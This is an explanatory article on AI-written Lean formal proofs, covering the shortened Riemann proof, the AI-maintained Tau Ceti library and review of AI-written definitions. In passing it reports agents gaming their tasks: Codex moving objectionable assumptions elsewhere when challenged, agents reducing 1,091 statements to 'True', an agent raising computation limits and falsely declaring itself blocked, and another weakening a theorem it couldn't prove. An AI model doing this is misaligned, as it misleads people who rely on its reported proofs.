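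The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If asked for a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the function should return an empty string, and its logical definition does. The compiled version, which runs faster, returned the entire original string. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code through a tactic called `native_decide`. An author could therefore use the definition to prove that the piece was empty, use the compiled code to prove that it wasn't, and derive any statement from the contradiction.

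The kernel had no bug. When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean adds an axiom asserting that the compiled code gave the right answer. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so replaying the file through it would not have exposed this trick. Statement matching that compared only the statements wouldn't have exposed it either, because the theorem was stated correctly.

Listing the axioms does expose use of the bug. For the Trail of Bits proof, Lean reports a fourth axiom whose name contains `native_decide`. The comparator tool would also reject the proof, since it checks the axioms against a permitted list. The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the Fermat and Riemann proofs depend on only the standard three axioms, so neither could have used it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair five days later.

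### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

The volunteers who mapped the Riemann proof also tried to shorten it, in a project called rh-trim, by looking for definitions and lemmas that the final theorem doesn't use. By Jay's account, deleting all of them would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the reduced version never compiled. Paul-Olivier Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that another community repository had cut the proof by about a fifth by 26 November.

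On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two editions of a rewritten proof he made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition keeps the code as short as possible, while the readable one has a clearer structure, explanations and a navigation guide.

| Version | Files | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17,507,967 |
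| After community trimming | not reported | not reported | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,927 |
| Compact edition | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

Counting all lines, the compact edition is about 155 times shorter than the original. Jay reports that it builds in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. The original took 21 hours on much more powerful hardware. The compact edition has an open-source licence, so others may change and share it.

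Sernau has disclosed only part of the method. He replaced definitions with their contents to produce one long proof, looked for simplifications, and packed the result into definitions again. Expanding the definitions exposed repetition that was hard to see while the steps were in different files. Some parts needed new mathematics. For example, the new proof uses a different argument to avoid a section of the original related to Vandiver's conjecture, a problem in number theory.

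Claude wrote all of the new Lean code and its documentation, and according to Jay, no mathematician had read the whole proof when it appeared. The five theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody needed to trust the rewriting process. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition, listed its axioms and ran comparator with six kernels, which took five hours. Everything passed. By matching statements, the community could replace almost all of a proof's text within a week and still know that it proved the same theorems.

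The community imported the readable edition in place of the trimmed original. Dehaye counted more than 2,000 further changes by the morning of 27 November, but the proof grew slightly, to 480,238 lines, and the number of declarations behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a larger mathematical idea. He had been developing a shorter proof of his own, so he has a stake in that view, and two days is little time to judge the effort. Another outsider, jychang, reported completing about 70% of a proof in 35,000 lines with one GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription. If the rest is proportionally as long, that proof would be shorter than the compact edition.

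### What the shortening shows about AI-written proofs

The original proof was highly redundant, but most of the redundancy was in code that the final theorem used. An author can prove the same fact in 50 files and use every copy, or write a long proof where a short one exists. Searching for unused code finds neither problem. The Fermat proof is probably redundant in the same way. Removing its verbatim copies would save about a fifth of the lines, and a rewrite might save far more, though nobody appears to have tried a rewrite on that scale.

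Part of the saving came from new arguments, so the rewrite doesn't measure redundancy alone. It also doesn't show the resources such a rewrite normally requires, because Sernau's team had several people and apparently generous access to Claude for a few days, and has not published how much computing it used.

The readable edition may be easier to repair than the compact one, despite having four times as many lines, because a maintainer can find out what a broken step was for. The compact edition was written to be short, and there is no published test of how well it holds up to change. PutnamBench proofs survived Lean upgrades less well after AI systems had shortened them. A shorter proof should still be easier to update in some respects, because a maintainer can rebuild it in an evening and errors can occur in fewer places.

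No published account describes anyone moving the Riemann proof, or either of its shorter forms, to a newer version of Lean or Mathlib. The original was already behind when it appeared, since it uses Lean 4.33.1 and Sutherland was running some of his checks with 4.36.0. Two of the checkers supplied with 4.36.0 didn't support one of the proof's data types, and a third couldn't read files from the older version, so Sutherland had to use other versions of those programs.

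Keeping the exported file is one way to preserve the result without an upgrade. Anyone with Lean 4.36.0, about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can check it without building anything. But the file contains finished proof terms instead of scripts, so it is of little use to someone who wants to extend the proof or use it with current Mathlib.

The Fermat proof provides the only figures for what an upgrade might involve. If 19% of the Riemann files also needed individual repair, that would mean about 33,000 files in the original proof and about 150 in the compact edition. The real percentage could be quite different, since each file in the compact edition contains much more of the proof. Whoever does the upgrade will also have to repeat the statement matching against the new Mathlib, because the theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which a later version may change.

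## Tau Ceti, a library written and maintained by AI

The Fermat proof has been through one upgrade, but a library goes through one every month or so while its contributors keep adding to it. In February 2026, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in *sloplib* what would happen if AI did all of that work. ("Slop" is slang for careless AI output.) AI systems would add the mathematics that Mathlib lacks, with proofs ten times too long and badly chosen definitions, and would handle every later repair, with enough money to keep the library running. Buzzard asked, "How does it collapse, if it collapses at all?" Buzzard knew that most of Mathlib's maintainers hated the idea but couldn't give a coherent argument against it.

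The replies continued for eleven days. Five months later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative helped start Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes, reviews and repairs all the mathematics. It has many more rules than the library Buzzard imagined, and several address problems people raised in February.

### The case for poor but correct proofs

Buzzard's Fermat project needed much textbook theory about elliptic curves that Mathlib didn't have, and progress was slow. Gaps in Mathlib also limit AI provers, which can't work on a question that nobody can state in Lean. Buzzard guessed that adding fewer than a thousand definitions would make it possible to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. Adding them to Mathlib would take several years, but adding them to a carelessly written AI library might take only months.

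On this view, an ugly proof does no harm if the kernel accepts it, because someone who uses the theorem relies only on its statement. Buzzard thought that even a tool that certified only a paper's main theorems would have a "terrific practical impact on mathematicians". If long proofs compiled slowly or broke often, maintainers could pay for more machines and more repair agents.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich listed the steps people take when they formalise a result, from searching the library for it to generalising and shortening the finished code, and asked which of them AI could never learn. One agent could write the proofs while others tidied the code. Kontorovich also relayed Christian Szegedy's argument that mathematics corrects itself, because if a definition is wrong, theorems that should follow from it won't, and whoever gets stuck will fix it.

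Terence Tao pointed out that the Equational Theories Project was already something similar. It had settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. About 600,000 of the answers have Lean proofs, and the rest follow from those. Automated provers and brute-force searches found nearly all of the proofs, and readers can learn something from very few of them. Tao thought such collections had a place in exploratory mathematics but advised against them for traditional research. They also take work to maintain, and Tao had found this one painful to upgrade in 2025.

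### Why others expected trouble

Anne Baanen's first thought was how much computing power it would take to compile the whole library. Mathlib already used ten dedicated build machines, and Buzzard had seen AI-written files that raised Lean's limit on computation to 100 million units, 500 times the default. Bryan Wang wondered whether such a library would still fit on an ordinary mathematician's computer.

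Joseph Myers suspected that Buzzard's factor of ten would apply more than once. Each proof might be ten times too long, there might be ten times as many lemmas as the argument needs, and agents that never write a general version might produce each larger piece in ten slightly different forms. With $n$ such levels, the total length is

$$L_{\text{AI}} = 10^n \, L_{\text{expert}}$$

For a small theory that an expert would write as 50 lemmas of 10 lines each, three levels work out like this:

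| | Calculation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Expert version | 50 lemmas × 10 lines | 500 |
| Proofs ten times as long | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Ten times as many lemmas | 500 × 100 | 50,000 |
| Ten variants of every piece | 10 × 500 × 100 | 500,000 |

This was a guess, but later evidence makes it look less extreme than it did in February. The original Riemann proof was about 155 times as long as its compact edition, or a little over two levels, although part of the saving came from new mathematics. Markus de Medeiros described someone's attempt to use AI to port Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean. The code was around ten times as long as it should have been. The early stages looked passable, but the later ones built on them were much worse. De Medeiros planned to rewrite that part instead of repairing it.

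Others were more worried about definitions. AI provers do well with Mathlib's definitions partly because people have surrounded them with useful lemmas, and Rémy Degenne asked how well they would do with definitions that AI had made up. Shreyas Srinivas had tried having OpenAI's Codex write its own definitions for a classic theorem, which says that networked computers can't always reach agreement if one of them may crash. The first definitions were fine. Then the agent began adding absurdly strong assumptions to its lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved them elsewhere or changed the definitions. Srinivas gave up in under three hours, and newer models have since come out, so this is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

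Michael Rothgang said that finding the right definition is the hardest part of differential geometry. As a test from number theory, Buzzard proposed defining a connected reductive group. Even an expert has to choose between a geometric and an algebraic version, and a colleague had sent Buzzard a long list of equivalent ways to express just one of the conditions. After rereading the list, Buzzard thought AI clearly wasn't ready. A cheap version of Claude then produced a definition that omitted the difficult condition.

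Alex Meiburg expected the errors to compound because language models tend to imitate the text they are given, so careless definitions in the library would lead to more careless definitions. Matthew Ballard added that very long proofs use up the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If they are right, clutter makes the library harder to use for AI as well as for people.

Meiburg and Szegedy disagree about whether further work exposes bad definitions. It exposes some of them. In the port of CompCert to Lean, agents tried and failed to prove a theorem about floating-point numbers, which led them to discover that it was false. But the 1,091 statements that agents had reduced to `True` didn't block anyone's work, and only a review found them.

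Some of the objections would apply even if the plan worked. Jireh Loreaux argued that people also formalise mathematics to explain it, teach it and find better abstractions, and that unreadable proofs help with none of these. Filippo Nuccio feared that the community would lose its shared knowledge of how to build a library, which newcomers now pick up by contributing. Patrick Massot thought it would be even worse if AI one day wrote a better Mathlib than people could, because he sees the point of pure mathematics as the pleasure of understanding it together.

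### Merely true and the deletion rule

In late 2025, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted the rules for merely-true, their proposed library without human review, but they hadn't launched it by the time of the discussion. The library would automatically accept anything that compiled and came from an approved account. According to the draft that the blogger thequantummilkman quotes, each account would have to belong to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work, and the only guards against abuse would be this identity requirement and increasingly long suspensions for vandals.

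Before each upgrade, the managers would label the last working version. They would then delete every file the upgrade had broken and announce the list of deleted files.

Floris van Doorn, who otherwise agreed with most of the critics, called this the "most genius rule" in the proposal. Van Doorn expected most AI-written files to fail at every upgrade. Deleting them would show which kinds of proof last and give people who build repair tools a steady supply of real broken proofs, which are scarce (see the section on proof repair). Van Doorn also expected upkeep to take little work, because most contributions would be separate files that no other file used.

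The blogger objects that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. This problem is more serious the more the files rely on one another. If one file in five breaks at an upgrade, independently of the others, a theorem whose proof is spread over ten files survives with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. In a collection of separate results, 80% would survive. The rule therefore works best for a library that nobody builds on, but Buzzard wanted it for one that people would build on.

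The blogger suggests replacing a broken proof with `sorry`, which would keep the statement available, so every file that used it could still compile. This doesn't help if the upgrade broke the statement or a definition. Ralf Stephan raised a different point, that a proof doesn't become invalid because Mathlib has changed. Merely-true's labels would preserve the old version, but new work couldn't build on it.

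### An expert reviews an AI-written proof

In June 2026, Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, reported what an expert thought of one AI-written development, before and after two weeks of cleaning up. Its subject was Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Sheaf cohomology measures, in numbered degrees, how far local information on a space fails to fit together globally. The theorem is that for a large class of spaces, nothing is left above the space's dimension:

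$$n > \dim X \;\Longrightarrow\; H^n(X, F) = 0$$

Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so Claude Code couldn't make the theorem trivial with a bad definition. They gave it a textbook excerpt containing the proof, and it finished in nine days, with about 5,000 lines and no `sorry`. One of them, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a library submission. They turned the review into a checklist and had Claude and Codex work through it, and then the same expert reviewed the code again. This is one project and the reviewer was also an author, but the criticisms are specific enough for others to check.

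The overall argument was sound, and Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that an agent could produce it. The definitions were the worst part. Of the 62 the agent introduced, the expert considered only one well made, and the agent had probably copied its design from a similar one in Mathlib. Some of the others gave a second name to something Mathlib already had. Others applied only to the case at hand, so a later user would need to define the general version and move every lemma over to it.

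One definition only restated that a number was less than the dimension of the space. A simplified version shows why this matters for maintenance:

```lean
def BelowDim (n d : Nat) : Prop := n < d

-- Fails: omega does not look inside BelowDim
example (n d : Nat) (h : BelowDim n d) : n + 1 ≤ d := by
  omega

-- Works, but depends on how BelowDim is written
example (n d : Nat) (h : BelowDim n d) : n + 1 ≤ d := by
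  unfold BelowDim at h
  omega
```

`omega` would succeed at once with the plain inequality `n < d`. The new name hides the inequality, so each proof has to unfold the definition first, and a later change to the definition can break them all. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but hardly any lemmas about it, and throughout its proofs the agent unfolded that definition in the same way instead of proving a few general facts to rely on.

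The theorem statements were also too narrow. In several places the agent set out to prove $x = y$ but proved only "if $x = 0$ then $y = 0$", because that was all it needed.

| | First version | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| File names and organisation | confusing | fixed |
| Theorem statements | too narrow to reuse | the agents made every change the expert had specified, but found almost none by themselves |
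| Lemmas about cohomology | missing | collected in one file of almost 800 lines, most of them useful for only one proof |
| Proofs | long and tied to the details of definitions | better, though some files were still hard to read |
| Definitions | mostly unnecessary or too specific | no noticeable improvement |

The agents did well when they could tell that a task was finished, for example when no file still contained an old name, but badly when they had to guess what future users would need. Ilin and Nugent conclude that experts should spend their time on definitions, statements and overall organisation, and leave narrow changes to agents. They also accept part of the argument for Buzzard's library, that a search agent could find useful facts in code like this even though a person would struggle to.

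When proofs hit Lean's limit on computation, the agent spent days raising the limit, at one point to 64 times the default. When it was told to return to the default, the number of unfinished proofs rose from 3 to 24, and it recovered mainly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas. The agent also kept declaring itself "blocked", so the standing instructions forbade this. The ban was fairly safe because the agent couldn't change the theorem statement. In the CertiRocq project, where the agent could change the statement, it weakened a theorem it couldn't prove, and a ban on reporting problems would make that more likely.

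At list prices, the recorded use of Claude would have cost about $13,000, though the researchers used a $200 subscription. Around $10,000 of that was for rereading files, error messages and library code, so clutter adds to the cost each time an agent rereads it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, the project's code repository, gives the total as about $15,000, or $3 per line of the finished code. Neither figure separates the clean-up from the original proof.

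### How Tau Ceti divides the work

In Tau Ceti, people write roadmaps, which are plans for formalising an area of mathematics, and other people review them. Planning was the job that the agents did worst in the Grothendieck project. The roadmaps are mostly prose with a little Lean, and one covers reductive groups, the subject of Buzzard's test. AI writes all the library's Lean code. People can report problems with the code, but AI fixes them.

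Contributors run a program called a worker on their own computers, using their own Claude or Codex subscriptions. In each round the worker picks one task and does it, then stops unless the contributor has asked it to continue. Maintenance and review come before new mathematics. Contributors can set the worker to do only new mathematics, but the project discourages this because it leaves existing contributions unattended.

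Each contribution must compile and pass automatic checks before an AI reviewer assesses it against human-written rubrics. The rubrics cover eleven subjects, including correctness, reuse, generality, naming and the design of definitions and their supporting lemmas. The reviewer must look for statements that mean the wrong thing or are trivially true, and for contributions that only move a difficulty somewhere else. It then approves the contribution, requests changes or blocks it.

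Other rules limit the damage a single contribution can do:

- It can add at most 3,000 lines and remove at most 2,000.
- A new file can have at most 1,250 lines.
- It can't change Lean's limits on computation.
- It can't depend on another contribution that is still waiting for review.

Ilin adds that Tau Ceti compares the computing work before and after each change, and accepts the change only if it passes this check. These rules directly address Baanen's concern about computing work, and would have stopped the Grothendieck agent from raising its limits. The size limits are still generous compared with the 100 to 200 lines that Rothgang recommends for Mathlib.

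The rubrics are the most interesting part of the design because they list the kinds of fault a reviewer should look for, and the Grothendieck agents could correct nearly any fault that somebody pointed out but rarely found one themselves. The agents also lacked the judgement to decide, for example, which definition a number theorist will want in three years, and a rubric can't supply that. Much therefore depends on how many of these decisions are made in advance in the roadmaps.

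It also depends on whether AI reviewers will reject contributions. When Xie and colleagues tested coding agents on old Mathlib contributions, the agents approved nearly all of them. Tau Ceti's reviewers have much more detailed instructions, and the project keeps a public archive of their reviews for evaluation.

It has also built prototype tests in which people and AI systems judge competing reviews, but its README includes no results from them. Automatic reviews were off when the project last described them, so contributors started reviews by hand.

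Tau Ceti's founders describe AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy". They hope that trust will come as the library gains theorems that connect each definition to the rest of mathematics. This resembles Szegedy's argument and has the same weakness, because people will notice a wrong definition only if they try to prove something that it makes false.

In February, Chris Birkbeck worried that people would stop contributing to Mathlib once a poor version of a result existed elsewhere. Tau Ceti's policy is to leave recent research to anyone who registers a credible plan to formalise it, and to delete any of its own material that interferes with a student's project. It won't hold back from formalising foundational material. Mathlib's contributors may take and improve anything in Tau Ceti, but Tau Ceti won't submit code to Mathlib, so it adds nothing to Mathlib's review queue.

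### How Tau Ceti follows Mathlib

Most projects upgrade when Mathlib makes a release. Tau Ceti follows the development version, which changes many times a day:

1. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has compiled successfully and has a complete set of compiled files to download.
2. It proposes moving Tau Ceti to that version, and keeps the target fixed while workers repair whatever breaks.
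3. Workers save unfinished repairs, so another session can continue them.
4. The whole library has to compile and pass its checks and review before the move goes through.
5. The next hourly run picks a new target.

If the agents did not target a fixed version of Mathlib, it could change again before they finished. Moves to a new version are exempt from the limits on added and removed lines, because one change to a basic definition can affect files throughout the library.

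Frequent upgrades should keep each repair small, and the old names of renamed lemmas will nearly always still work. But this works only if repairs are quick. If one takes a week, the next upgrade includes another week of Mathlib changes and probably breaks more. Giving maintenance priority over new proofs helps to prevent this, though the library then grows more slowly when Mathlib is changing quickly.

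Tau Ceti also accepts Mathlib's design decisions. If Mathlib adds its own version of something already in Tau Ceti, contributors can label the work of switching to it. Switching avoids two competing definitions, but the agents have to replace working code each time.

### Size, build time and missing figures

Tau Ceti launched in July 2026, according to the Lean FRO's timeline. By 21 September it had 1.46 million lines, whereas Mathlib took about six years to reach a million. Ilin compiled Tau Ceti, Mathlib and Lean Pool once each on the same 16-processor machine, using slightly different versions of Lean.

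| Library | Million lines | Build time, minutes | Processor hours | Processor hours per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.33 | 35.8 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Lean Pool | 3.23 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| Tau Ceti | 1.46 | 30.9 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

Tau Ceti took about a quarter more processor time per line to compile than Mathlib, far from the runaway processor use that people feared in February. The Fermat proof, whose agents often raised Lean's limits, needs about 43 core-hours per million lines on a different machine. Comparing time per line doesn't test Myers's estimate, because a library full of duplicates can still compile quickly per line. To test it, somebody would have to compare how many lines Tau Ceti and an expert need for the same theory.

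Neither Tau Ceti's README nor Ilin's comparison includes the figures that matter most for maintenance: how long a version bump usually takes, how often attempts fail and how much repairs cost. The library was on a preliminary release of Lean 4.34.0 in September, and the README now uses a 4.36.0 version as an example, so the agents have evidently kept it working through more than one release. The code and its history are public, so an outsider could probably work out how long the bumps take and how often they fail. The cost would be harder to find, since contributors pay for their own AI use.

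Buzzard had asked people to assume enough funding, which Tau Ceti doesn't yet have. The project pays for the initial checks and reviews of individual contributors' work, though it says it has no real budget for them. It hopes that large contributors will eventually pay for everyone's reviews.

The price of an AI review appears to vary widely in Lean Pool's records. The median estimated cost of 285 early reports was 20 cents. A later service divided large contributions into parts to read more of them, and the median cost of its six recorded reports was the equivalent of $89. The maintainers had switched that service off by September.

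The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that depend on the library, including Lean Pool. This is promising for a library intended for reuse, though several of the nine come from people close to the project.

### What Lean Pool and Palomar keep working

Lean Pool keeps finished projects compiling together as Lean and Mathlib change, whether people or AI wrote them. Unlike Tau Ceti, it doesn't merge their definitions into one theory. The Palomar registry, which Kim Morrison launched in 2026, keeps a permanent record of a particular version of a project once Lean and the independent checker nanoda have accepted it and an automated review has compared its statements with its claims. Authors who update their project have to submit it again. Palomar would be the place to confirm a 2026 result ten years later, but Lean Pool or Tau Ceti would be better for using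 that result with current Mathlib.

Lean Pool has published more about its repairs than Tau Ceti has. When Lean Pool moved to Lean 4.34.0, 95 of its 97 repair jobs succeeded. The accepted upgrade changed 5,951 lines in 639 files, or about 0.2% of the archive. Nobody recorded the money or human hours spent on any of the six upgrades.

Ilin reports that some of those repairs strengthened the assumptions of supporting lemmas in the archive, so these lemmas now apply to fewer cases. Changes in Mathlib may have made this necessary. The successful build shows that the new statements work together, but Ilin notes that it doesn't show that every statement is equivalent to the old one. A user whose project needed a lemma in its earlier form might discover the difference only when a proof failed.

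*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise between Mathlib's human review and Tau Ceti's AI review. In its library for one branch of applied mathematics, experts would confirm that each formal statement matches the intended one, and nobody would read the proofs. It is uncertain how much work this would save. In the February discussion, Buzzard thought that checking the important definitions would take little time. But Chris Henson, who works mostly on formalised computer science, spent considerable effort checking any definition that AI had helped to write.
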